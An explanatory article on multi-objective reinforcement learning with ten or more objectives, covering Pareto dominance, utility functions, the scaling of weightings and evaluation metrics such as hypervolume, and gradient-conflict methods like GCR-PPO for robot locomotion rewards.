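# Reinforcement learning with ten or more conflicting objectives

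## Vector rewards, trade-offs and what "optimising ten goals" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to make the total reward as large as possible. The standard problem has a single reward, so an engineer who wants a dam to generate electricity, supply farmers with water and keep the lakeshore from flooding must combine these goals into one number before training starts.

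In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of numbers at each step, one for each goal, and how to trade the goals off against each other becomes an explicit part of the problem. Most published work uses two to four goals, but practical problems often have more. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) mention an analysis of military purchasing that weighs some seventeen objectives in choosing a single tank.

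### A reward with d entries

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, and not on how the agent got there. The multi-objective version has six parts:

- S, the set of states (the situations the agent can be in)
- A, the set of actions
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state
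- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- μ, the probabilities of the possible starting states
- R, the reward function, which returns d numbers at every step, one for each objective

Only R differs from the ordinary model, where d is 1. The change is also small in software. In the Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium*, an open-source collection of test environments for multi-objective reinforcement learning, each action returns an array of rewards instead of a single number.

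Adding up the rewards over time gives the return vector of a policy π:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Each r is a vector of d rewards, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Vᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total reward on objective i under policy π.

With one objective, either one of two policies has the higher return or they tie. With ten, policy A may do better than policy B on objective 3 and worse on objective 7, and then the return vectors alone do not rank them. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) conclude in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that nobody can tell which values are optimal without extra information about how to prioritise the objectives. This is already true with two objectives, and a better learning algorithm does not help, because the missing information is about what somebody wants.

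### Utility functions, dominance and the two solution sets

A utility function supplies the missing piece. It takes a return vector and gives back one number, which says how much a particular person values that vector. The simplest kind is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation:

u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the weighted sum with a mine that yields several minerals. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, and its weight is that mineral's price per kilo, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The utility is then proportional to what all the minerals would sell for.

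Weighted sums are popular for a reason that is pure algebra. Weighting the totals gives the same answer as weighting the rewards step by step and then totalling:

w · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … ] = E[ w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + … ]

So an engineer who knows the weights can, in theory, reduce ten objectives to one by computing the weighted sum of the rewards at every step and using it as the reward for any standard algorithm.

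Often nobody knows the weights, or a weighted sum is the wrong shape for what people want. Some policies can still go in the bin. A return vector V Pareto-dominates another vector V′ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every i, and Vᵢ > V′ᵢ for some i

Anyone who likes more of each objective, other things being equal, will take V over V′. The policies that survive this test make up the Pareto front, the set of achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates:

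PF = { π : there is no π′ for which V(π′) dominates V(π) }

The convex coverage set (CCS) is the part of the front that matters to people whose utility is a weighted sum. For every choice of weights w it contains a policy π that does at least as well as any alternative π′:

w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every π′

It can be a good deal smaller than the front.

### A policy that no weighted sum picks

Suppose there are two objectives and three policies, with return vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies' scores are the weighted sums 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The first two scores add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and (4, 4) never has the highest score for any w.

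Yet neither extreme dominates (4, 4), because each is worse on one objective. The balanced policy is on the Pareto front but outside the convex coverage set, and someone could easily want it. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine owner prefers a site with some of both minerals because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though the site yields too little for any set of prices to make it the most profitable. One utility function that captures this preference is the minimum, u(V) = min(V₁, V₂), which gives (4, 4) a value of 4 and both extremes a value of 0.

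The return (4, 4) is undominated only among the three fixed policies listed. If the agent may toss a coin at the start to choose between the two extreme policies, its expected return is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Alternating between actions can have the same effect without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Neither always taking the first action nor always taking the second dominates always taking the third, but a policy that alternates between the first two beats it on both objectives when γ is above 0.5. In general, where random mixing is acceptable, mixtures of policies from the convex coverage set are enough to build the entire Pareto front.

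Whether mixing is acceptable depends on the task. Roijers and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where one patient might get full relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither. The averages look excellent, but each patient has reason to complain. The coin toss above has the same flaw, because its average return is (5, 5), with a minimum of 5, but every run ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), with a minimum of 0. Researchers therefore distinguish two criteria. *Scalarised expected returns* averages the returns first and then applies the utility function, which suits someone who will use the policy for many runs. *Expected scalarised returns* applies the utility function to each run and then averages, which suits someone who gets only one run. The two criteria always agree for weighted sums but can lead to quite different policies for other utility functions. Hayes and colleagues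 call the single-run criterion badly understudied in reinforcement learning.

Utility functions other than weighted sums also make learning harder. Suppose the utility is again the minimum, and an agent reaches a state where it can collect either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has already earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), since the other action would leave it at (9, 4). The best action therefore depends on what the agent earned earlier. Standard algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state without taking past rewards into account, so they need to be modified for such utilities. This partly explains why weighted sums dominate in practice. Felten, Alegre and colleagues, in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*,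 list eleven algorithms in their 2023 software library, and eight of them assume a weighted sum.

### One policy or many

A single-policy method learns one policy for a trade-off fixed in advance. It is the natural choice when the utility function is known and unlikely to change. If that function is also a weighted sum, there is little need for special multi-objective methods.

Multi-policy methods learn many policies, or one adjustable policy, to cover many trade-offs. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for them, both in a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. In the first, the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes daily. Recomputing the plan every morning may be infeasible, so the operator computes a set of policies once and looks up the right one when the price is known. In the second, the price never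 becomes known, because one of the costs is a beautiful view spoiled by a new railway line, or because the decision belongs to a committee whose members disagree. The method then lays out the options for whoever has to decide. Decision analysts have long known that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put weights on hypothetical ones.

Hayes and colleagues add cases in which preferences shift after training, for instance when a new government takes over a defence budget. In another of their examples, a city trains a traffic controller with pollution as one objective, then finds that pollution is high around a school. It splits the objective into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. Repeated splits like this can take a problem from four objectives to ten without anyone planning it.

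Not everyone accepts that vector rewards are necessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Roijers and colleagues read this as the claim that a task with several goals can always be converted into one with a single reward. They reply that someone has to specify the utility function and that standard methods have to be able to solve the resulting single-reward problem, and either step can fail.

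Hayes and colleagues object on more practical grounds. Engineers who combine everything into one reward usually guess some weights, train, look at the behaviour and guess again. They see only the policies they happen to try, and doubling the weight on power output does not double the power. They also end up deciding trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide. As evidence, the guide compares two studies of the same control task, engaging a clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found some better policies. This is a fair illustration, but the task has only two objectives, so trying out alternatives is still easy.

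### Three claims in one sentence

"This agent optimises ten objectives" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Optimising ten goals can mean training one policy on a weighted sum of ten rewards. A good result then shows that the agent can learn from that sum under the weights the engineer chose, but not that it does well on each objective. With equal weights, a policy that scores 10 on nine objectives and 0 on the last averages 9 and beats a policy that scores 8 on all ten. If the last objective is safety, the total doesn't reveal the failure. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) similarly argues that weighted sums in robotics take little compute but hide conflicts and need carefully chosen weights, which may not transfer to another task.

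A reward with ten terms may contain far fewer than ten conflicting objectives. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) examines a classic two-objective test in which a submarine trades time against treasure. The paper treats conflict as essential to the definition of a multi-objective problem. If an agent can maximise two objectives together, they are equivalent to their sum and count as one.

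A more ambitious meaning is that a set of policies, or one adjustable policy, covers the trade-offs among the ten objectives. To support this claim, researchers must test many weightings or utility functions and check that the set contains a policy close to the best achievable one for each. A single trained policy is only one point on the front. In the earlier example, an agent trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 will find (10, 0), but that run doesn't show whether (0, 10) is achievable.

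The sentence can also mean that the agent picks the right trade-off itself. Even a complete and exact Pareto front is no evidence of this, because it includes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) without marking any of them as correct. The standard of correctness has to come from outside the reward vector, either from people's preferences or from a limit or ranking that someone imposes. A test would have to compare the agent's choices with that standard in situations where nobody gave it the weights.

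Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A robot that walks well when trained on the sum of ten rewards may fail when those rewards are weighted differently, and a method that covers every weighting may have no way to choose among them.

### How little of the literature reaches ten

Problems with a large number of objectives are usually called "many-objective", though there is no agreed threshold. According to the Deep Sea Treasure review, most researchers draw the line around four, while one definition requires "significantly more than five". A problem with ten objectives counts as many-objective under either threshold.

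In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues found that most research on multi-objective sequential decision-making dealt with only a few objectives, and that many-objective problems had "received little consideration so far". Evolutionary optimisation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and variation, already had a branch for problems with four to more than fifty objectives. Researchers in that field had found that many algorithms that did well with a few objectives scaled poorly, and Roijers and colleagues expected the same in sequential decision-making. They noted that one of the planning algorithms in their survey could handle at most two objectives, while engineers were already working on jet engine controllers with eight.

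Eight years later, Hayes and colleagues still found "only minimal work" on many-objective planning and reinforcement learning in their guide, which came out as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. They name three examples. The first is a traffic problem with 11 objectives, but that study was about finding out what people want rather than learning policies for 11 objectives. The second, on a water reservoir, mapped the objectives onto a smaller number. The third tested bandit algorithms with no more than five objectives. Bandits are a simplified setting in which the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options.

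The standard benchmarks fall in the same range. Nearly every test problem in the guide's table has two or three objectives. The library that Felten and colleagues released in 2023 has more than twenty environments, almost all with two to four. Its reservoir simulation has four rewards, but only two are on by default. The exceptions are a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives (progress, time, deaths, coins and enemies killed) and the "fruit tree" with six, in which the agent moves down a branching tree to a piece of fruit and is scored on its protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals and water. Researchers still use the fruit tree to test scale. *One Model for All* (2026), which presents a method for steering language models between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, uses it to show that the method extends to "more objectives". In a neighbouring field, *Multi-Objective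 Search* (2025), an overview of algorithms for finding paths that are good on several criteria, reports that most of them scale poorly beyond two or three criteria.

*GraphAllocBench* (2026) is a benchmark with up to 20 objectives, in which an agent divides resources among products according to weights it receives as input. Performance stayed fairly stable as the number of objectives quadrupled, provided the network was large enough and trained for long enough. However, the test was easy because each objective depended on its own product and rose with the amount produced, so every outcome that used all the resources was on the Pareto front. The paper limits its conclusion to objectives of this kind.

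## Why each added objective makes learning harder, and how success is measured

A learning algorithm improves by comparing policies and keeping the better ones. With ten objectives, it seldom finds one policy that beats another on every objective, and it has far more trade-offs to cover. Both effects are large, can be calculated by hand, and distort the scores that researchers use to compare algorithms.

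### Dominance stops sorting policies

Take two policies with random return vectors, where each entry is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. On any one objective the first policy has a 1/2 chance of being ahead, so it is ahead on all d of them with probability (1/2)^d. The second policy has the same chance. The probability that either dominates the other is therefore

2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d)

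If two policies are equally likely to be better on each objective, independently of the others, the chance that one is better on all of them is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/512 with ten and 1/32,768 with sixteen. With ten or more objectives, then, almost every comparison leaves neither policy better on all of them.

In practice an algorithm compares a new policy with everything it has found so far, which gives dominance more chances to work. Let M(n, d) be the expected number of undominated vectors among n random ones with d objectives. Then

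M(n, d) = Σ M(k, d−1) / k, summed over k = 1, …, n, with M(k, 1) = 1

This follows from sorting the vectors from best to worst on the last objective. Only the k − 1 vectors ahead of the one in position k can dominate it. They already beat it on the last objective, so whether any of them dominates it depends only on the other d − 1 objectives. On average, M(k, d−1) of the first k vectors are undominated on those objectives, and each of the k is equally likely to be one of them. The vector in position k therefore survives with probability M(k, d−1)/k, and adding these probabilities over all n positions gives M(n, d). *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the same recurrence as a probability for a single vector.

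For 1,000 vectors and two objectives, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, so dominance eliminates more than 99% of the candidates. Repeating the calculation gives 29 remaining candidates for three objectives, 76 for four, 765 for ten and 989 for sixteen.

A common approximation for this number, (ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!, is badly wrong here because it holds only when d stays fixed and n grows without limit. For 1,000 vectors it gives a reasonable 6.9 at two objectives, but only 99 at ten and about 3 at sixteen, which would wrongly imply that sixteen objectives are easier than two.

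Jacobovic and Zuk prove that, when the entries are continuous, a set of n vectors goes from nearly all dominated to nearly all undominated as the number of objectives, d, passes about ln n. That threshold is ten objectives for about 22,000 vectors and sixteen for nearly nine million. When rewards have only a few possible values, the switch takes more objectives. If every objective is a pass or a fail with even odds, the threshold rises to about 2.9 × ln n, or roughly twenty objectives for 1,000 vectors. The proof for this case counts an exact tie as dominance, but the paper's simulations suggest a similar threshold under the usual definition.

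This matters for any algorithm that uses dominance to decide which policies to store. Suppose an agent finds policies one at a time and stores each one that no earlier policy dominates. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) points out that, for independent entries, the number of these "records" with d objectives follows the same distribution as the number of undominated vectors with d + 1, because order of arrival acts as one more objective. So an agent that finds 1,000 random policies with ten objectives stores about 845 of them, and about 765 are still undominated at the end.

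A related problem affects Pareto conditioned networks, which are neural networks that take a desired return vector as input and learn by imitating past runs that came close to the current front. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, warn that the set of undominated solutions can grow exponentially with the number of states and objectives, which makes it hard to maintain a good store of runs to imitate. If nearly every run is on the front, closeness to the front no longer identifies the runs worth imitating.

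### When the number of objectives misleads

A real policy's returns on different objectives are related, and these relationships can matter more than the number of objectives. For example, a delivery robot that drives faster arrives sooner, uses more energy and probably hits more things.

*Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses random points whose entries are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so a high value on one objective leaves less room for the others. For two objectives and 1,000 points, its formula implies about 55 undominated points, compared with 7.5 when the entries are independent. Two opposed objectives therefore produce more undominated points than three independent ones (29) but fewer than four (76).

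Alignment makes learning easier, so ten aligned objectives are easier to learn than three opposed ones. If an agent can maximise all ten together, they amount to one objective, and the Pareto front is a single point. But if the returns of three objectives always add up to 100, no policy can gain on one without losing on another, so every distinct outcome is on the front.

Most problems fall between these extremes. A city might treat average delay, longest queue and number of stops as three traffic objectives, though all three mostly track congestion. This kind of overlap is the reason for compressing a sixteen-objective traffic problem into four objectives.

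### The number of possible weightings

A multi-policy method for weighted sums has to do well for every choice of weights. The crudest approach is to put a grid over the weights and train one policy at each grid point. If the weights move in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, the number of grid points is the number of ways to share ten tenths among d objectives:

C(d + 9, 10) = (d + 9)! / (10! × (d − 1)!)

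This gives 11 weightings for two objectives, 92,378 for ten and 3,268,760 for sixteen. If each training run took an hour, the two-objective grid would take 11 hours on one machine, and the ten-objective grid would take ten and a half years.

The ten-objective grid is also much coarser than its size suggests. Only one of its 92,378 points gives every objective a weight above zero, the point with 0.1 on each. With sixteen objectives and the same 0.1 step, at least six objectives have a weight of zero at every point, and any particular objective, such as safety, has a weight of zero at 60% of the points. Halving the step to 0.05 increases the ten-objective grid to about ten million points.

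These figures overstate the work a good algorithm must do, since many neighbouring weightings share the same best policy. Hayes and colleagues describe the simplest multi-policy methods as loops that rerun a single-policy learner with different settings. A naive loop may learn the same policy several times, or need very small steps between weightings to avoid missing one. Reusing earlier results and choosing the next weighting adaptively both reduce the computation. However, an algorithm that skips most of the grid needs some reason to believe that the skipped weightings would add nothing important, and there are many more of them at d = 10. Committing to a single weighting avoids the grid, though the learner may still face gradient conflict, where the parameter change that improves one objective worsens another.

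### A front can explode with two objectives

Not all of this difficulty comes from the number of objectives. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with just two, adapted from earlier work. An agent makes N decisions in a row, each between two actions. The first decision adds 1 point to one objective or the other, the second adds 2 points, the third adds 4, and so on.

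With three decisions, the agent can split 7 points in eight ways, from (0, 7), (1, 6) and (2, 5) up to (7, 0). None of these dominates another, because the total is always 7. With N decisions there are 2^N different outcomes, all on the Pareto front. Ten decisions give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion.

So a long task can have an unmanageable front with only two goals. Perny and colleagues add that even deciding whether some deterministic policy dominates a given return vector is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. If an algorithm struggles on a ten-objective problem, the length of the task may contribute as much as the number of objectives. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold the task fixed and vary only d.

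The number of policies needed also depends on what the user wants. All the outcomes in the chain lie on a straight line, so a user who has a weighted-sum utility or accepts random mixing needs only the two policies at its ends. Only a user who insists on deterministic policies and might want any split needs all 2^N.

Approximation helps too, and here the number of objectives comes back. Suppose the user will accept any outcome within 10% of the one they wanted on every objective. Perny and colleagues explain a result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that divides the range of each objective into steps, each 10% higher than the last, and keeps one outcome per cell of the resulting grid. If returns run from 1 up to K and the tolerance is ε, the number of cells is at most

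(log K / log(1 + ε))^d, with the fraction rounded up

For a chain of thirty decisions, with returns up to about a billion, this gives 219 steps per objective. With two objectives, the grid has 219², or about 48,000, cells in place of a billion outcomes. With ten objectives over the same range, the upper limit is 219^10, or about 2.5 × 10^23, cells, though most may well be empty. Approximation therefore keeps the number of cells manageable in a long task when d is small, but doesn't guarantee this when d is large, because d is the exponent.

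### Hypervolume and its reference point

After an algorithm produces a set of policies, researchers need to measure how good the set is. Felten and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which measure suits which problem. Their library computes all the common measures.

Hypervolume is the most traditional. Choose a reference point r that is worse than anything of interest. Each return vector v in the set F spans a box with r at one corner and v at the opposite one, and the hypervolume is the volume that the boxes cover together:

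HV(F, r) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, v], for all v in F

A larger value is better. A policy adds to it by reaching a region that no other policy reaches, so the measure reflects both quality and variety. It can be calculated without assuming how anyone weights the objectives.

Hypervolume depends on a reference point, and the choice of point can determine which algorithm scores higher. In the earlier example of three policies with returns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), suppose one algorithm finds the two extremes and another finds only the balanced policy. With the reference point at (−1, −1), the extremes cover an area of 21 and the balanced policy covers 25, so the second algorithm scores higher. With the reference point at (−10, −10), the areas are 300 and 196, so the first algorithm scores higher even though the policies are the same.

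According to Felten and colleagues, the reference point is typically an estimate of the worst possible return on each objective, for example the lowest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With a worst reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, this is −100. If every policy in the comparison scores between −10 and 0 on that objective, the corresponding sides of their boxes are all between 90 and 100 long, so a difference that may matter a great deal to the user has little effect on the volume.

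Computing the hypervolume also takes longer as objectives are added. With two objectives, a program can sort the policies and add up rectangles, but with more, the boxes overlap in complicated ways. A simple exact method cuts the space at every policy's value on every objective, which creates up to m^d cells for m policies and d objectives. For 100 policies, that is 10,000 cells with two objectives and 10^20 with ten. Better exact algorithms exist, but their worst-case running time still climbs steeply with d. Sampling random points and counting how many fall inside a box is faster, but most of the points can miss, since a box that reaches halfway along each of ten objectives fills only 1/1,024 of the space.

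### Why hypervolume ratios look so large

If, for every policy of method B, method A has one that is 20% farther from the reference point on every objective, then A's hypervolume is 1.2^d times B's, where d is the number of objectives. A's hypervolume is therefore 1.44 times B's with two objectives, 6.2 times with ten, and 18.5 times with sixteen, although its advantage on each objective is the same.

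Taking the d-th root undoes this. If a paper reports a tenfold improvement in hypervolume with ten objectives, that corresponds to a gain of about 26% on each objective, because the tenth root of 10 is about 1.26. That is still a good result, but the tenfold figure makes it sound larger.

The root is only a kind of average over the objectives. A method could also get the ratio of 6.2 by reaching 6.2 times as far on one objective and matching the other method on the remaining nine, or by finding a wider variety of policies. Checking whether a particular objective, such as safety, improved therefore requires looking at its returns. The root also measures distances from the reference point, not raw returns, so moving that point may change a 26% gain to 5% or 100%.

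### Sparsity and expected utility

Sparsity measures how far apart the policies in a set are. Sort the values that the m policies achieve on objective j from highest to lowest, and write Lⱼ(i) for the i-th value on the list. Then

S(F) = 1/(m − 1) × Σⱼ Σᵢ (Lⱼ(i) − Lⱼ(i+1))²

Lower sparsity is supposed to be better, since smaller gaps give the user a finer choice. The set (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a sparsity of 200, and adding (4, 4) lowers it to 52. But a set containing only (4, 4) and (4.1, 3.9) has a nearly perfect sparsity of 0.02, even though it gives the user practically no choice. Sparsity is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of quality and range. It also depends heavily on units because the gaps are squared. Switching one objective from kilograms to grams multiplies its contribution by a million.

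Sparsity has a further flaw when there are many objectives, because the formula treats each objective separately. Suppose eleven policies take the whole numbers from 0 to 10 on each of ten objectives, with each value taken once. The sparsity is 10 however those values are combined into policies. The values are evenly spaced on every objective, even though eleven points leave most of a ten-dimensional space empty.

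The expected utility metric starts from the user. It draws weightings from some distribution, finds the best policy in the set for each, and averages the resulting utilities:

EU(F) = average over w of [ the largest w·v for any v in F ]

A utility-based measure takes little computation even with many objectives. Scoring 1,000 policies under 100 weightings of ten objectives takes a million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. The measure is also easier to interpret, because it estimates what a user would get. Hayes and colleagues recommend utility-based measures for this reason and find measures such as hypervolume hard to interpret from a user's point of view.

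However, the measure's usefulness depends on how accurate its assumptions about users are. It usually assumes that everyone has a weighted-sum utility. In the running example, with all weightings equally likely, the two extreme policies score 7.5, and adding (4, 4) does not change the score. Yet the addition would raise the value from 0 to 4 for a user who cares only about the worse of the two objectives.

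The distribution of weights matters more as the number of objectives, d, grows. If all weightings are equally likely, the chance that a given objective gets more than half the total weight is 2^(1−d). With ten objectives, a user who puts most of the weight on safety turns up about once in 512 random draws, so a set of policies could serve that user terribly and still have an excellent average. Michailidis and colleagues use evenly spread weightings instead of random draws, which covers the space better, but their paper gives the number as 50 in one place and 100 in another. Either number can be enough to estimate an average, but not to rule out a bad failure at a weighting between those tested.

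*Maximum utility loss* addresses this by reporting the worst case. For each weighting, it subtracts the best utility in the learned set from the best utility on a reference front, and it keeps the largest difference. The reference would ideally be the true front, but with ten objectives that is usually unknown. Felten and colleagues describe a common workaround for *inverted generational distance*, which measures how far the learned set is from a reference front. Researchers pool the best return vectors from several training runs and use them as the reference. If every run misses the same region, the pooled front misses it too, and the score does not reflect the gap.

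Real algorithms can rank differently on these measures. Felten and colleagues ran several methods ten times each on a simulated running robot with two objectives, speed and energy use. Two related algorithms, GPI-LS and GPI-PD, did better on hypervolume and expected utility, while PGMORL and CAPQL did better on sparsity because they found denser fronts. With two objectives, the researchers could plot the fronts and see why the rankings differed. With ten, the fronts can't be plotted this way, so researchers have to rely much more on the summary measures.

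### What the standard tests cover

The appendix to Felten and colleagues' toolkit lists the reward vectors of sixteen main environments. The last column of the table below shows how many of these environments have each number of objectives, d, using the full four-objective version of the water reservoir. The other columns give the results of the calculations above for the same values of d.

| Objectives (d) | Chance that one of two random vectors dominates the other | Expected undominated vectors among 1,000 | Weightings in steps of 0.1 | Toolkit environments |
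|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 7.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 29 | 66 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76 | 286 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 157 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 270 | 3,003 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 765 | 92,378 | 0 |
| 16 | 1/32,768 | 989 | 3,268,760 | 0 |

Eleven of the sixteen have two or three objectives. With so few, dominance still removes about 97% or more of random candidates, and trying a full grid of weightings is practical. An algorithm can therefore do very well on these without being able to handle ten objectives.

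The largest test, the fruit tree, is easier than one might expect for a problem with six objectives. At its greatest depth, seven left-or-right choices, it has only 2^7 = 128 fruits, so a program could find the exact Pareto front by visiting every one. The test measures whether a network can represent trade-offs among six objectives, but it barely tests an agent's ability to discover them in a large environment.

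Michailidis and colleagues similarly complain that existing benchmarks with discrete actions often have few states and actions or few objectives. In their environment, an agent draws a new transport line across a map of Xi'an or Amsterdam. Each objective is the share of one group's travel demand that the line satisfies, and the experimenter can divide the city into two to ten groups. This keeps the map and the length of the task fixed while d changes, which is the comparison that Perny and colleagues' chain shows is needed. However, the groups are bands of average house prices, so all ten objectives are of the same kind. A line through a mixed neighbourhood can serve several of them at once, which is not true of objectives such as speed and energy use.

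## Adding ten or more rewards together: weighted sums and conflicting gradients

Engineers who train walking robots already optimise ten or more goals at once by adding the rewards together. The reward for a human-shaped robot usually has a few terms for the task, such as moving at the commanded speed, and many penalties for moving badly. The reward in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) penalises, among other things, high torque, abrupt changes of action, tilting, joints beyond their limits, sliding feet, stumbling and unwanted contact with the surroundings. The reward in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) has at least 17 terms, and Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that such rewards often have 20 or more.

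### Weights set by hand

Somebody has to choose a weight for each term. *VB-Com* (2025), a paper on humanoids that walk with unreliable vision, uses the same list of terms for two robots. It weights reaching the goal speed at 5 for one robot and 2 for the other, collisions at −15 for both, and joint acceleration at −0.00000025. These numbers are a poor guide to importance because they also convert units. Squared joint accelerations can be very large, so a tiny weight may still produce a sizeable penalty.

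A weight that works well for one task can work badly for another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated dog to run, with a penalty on motor torque. The dog ran with a penalty weight of 0.01 but crawled with a weight of 0.1, which had worked well when the task was only to walk. In the total reward, the energy saved by crawling offsets the lost speed.

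Engineers can make the reward weights easier to choose. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, the penalties start at zero and grow during training, which makes the exact weights matter less, though the researchers still adjusted four weights by hand for humanoids. Seo and colleagues also phase in their penalties, but they mainly simplify the problem by dropping most of the reward terms. With fewer than ten terms, they trained two humanoid robot models in 15 minutes on one graphics card to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes. If a robot can walk well without the other terms, many of them may not have been separate goals.

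### A separate gradient for each reward

Many of these robots learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps. The policy is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. After each batch of experience, PPO computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the reward fastest, and moves the parameters along it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so ten reward terms contribute ten gradients, and ordinary PPO follows only their total. If one term would raise a parameter by 3 and another would lower it by 3, the two cancel and the parameter doesn't change.

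GCR-PPO (GCR stands for "gradient conflict resolution") keeps the ten gradient directions separate until the end of each update. Munn, Tidd and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*.

GCR-PPO first changes the critic, a second network that predicts the total future reward from each state. Its critic has one output for each of the K reward terms, instead of the usual single output. The output V⁽ᵏ⁾(s) predicts the future total of term k from state s. Other robotics researchers separate the terms more coarsely. *BeamDojo* (2025) sorts them into two groups, one for locomotion and one for footholds, and *SSR* (2026) has separate critics for locomotion, footholds and style.

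From these predictions the algorithm computes advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. For term k at time t, the one-step surprise is

δₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ + γV⁽ᵏ⁾(sₜ₊₁) − V⁽ᵏ⁾(sₜ)

The advantage Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the sum of this surprise and the later ones, with each later one shrunk by another factor of γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Hard braking might have a positive advantage for avoiding contact and a negative one for speed, and a single combined advantage would show only the net value.

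The algorithm then subtracts the average from each term's advantages and divides them all by the same number, the standard deviation of the summed advantages. Dividing each term by its own standard deviation would erase the relative sizes that the engineer's weights give the terms. GCR-PPO therefore still depends on hand-set weights.

PPO's usual formula, applied to each term separately, now gives K gradients, g⁽¹⁾ to g⁽ᴷ⁾. Two of them conflict if their inner product is negative:

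g⁽ⁱ⁾ · g⁽ʲ⁾ < 0

Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, so a small step that follows one makes the other objective worse. Ten reward terms make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of gradients to check, and twenty make 190.

When two gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the part of gradient i that points against gradient j:

g⁽ⁱ⁾ ← g⁽ⁱ⁾ − (g⁽ⁱ⁾ · g⁽ʲ⁾ / ‖g⁽ʲ⁾‖²) g⁽ʲ⁾

The remainder is at right angles to g⁽ʲ⁾, so a small step along it leaves objective j roughly unchanged. This projection comes from PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one network on several tasks. PCGrad adjusts both gradients in a conflicting pair.

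GCR-PPO adds a priority rule. The engineer labels each term as part of the task or as a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the robot's movements stable, efficient or within limits. When a task term conflicts with a regulariser, only the regulariser's gradient changes. When two task terms or two regularisers conflict, both gradients change, as in PCGrad. The final update is the sum of the adjusted gradients.

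Suppose a policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 0) and the regulariser's gradient is (−3, 1). Their inner product is −6, so they conflict. To a first approximation, a step changes each objective by the inner product of the step with that objective's gradient.

| Rule | Combined step | Effect on the task | Effect on the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −2 | +4 |
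| PCGrad, both adjusted | (0.2, 1.6) | +0.4 | +1 |
| GCR-PPO, task first | (2, 1) | +4 | −5 |

With the plain sum, the regulariser's larger gradient outweighs the task's, so the task objective gets worse. PCGrad improves both objectives, but slowly. The task-first rule improves the task objective as much as optimising it alone would, but the regulariser objective gets worse.

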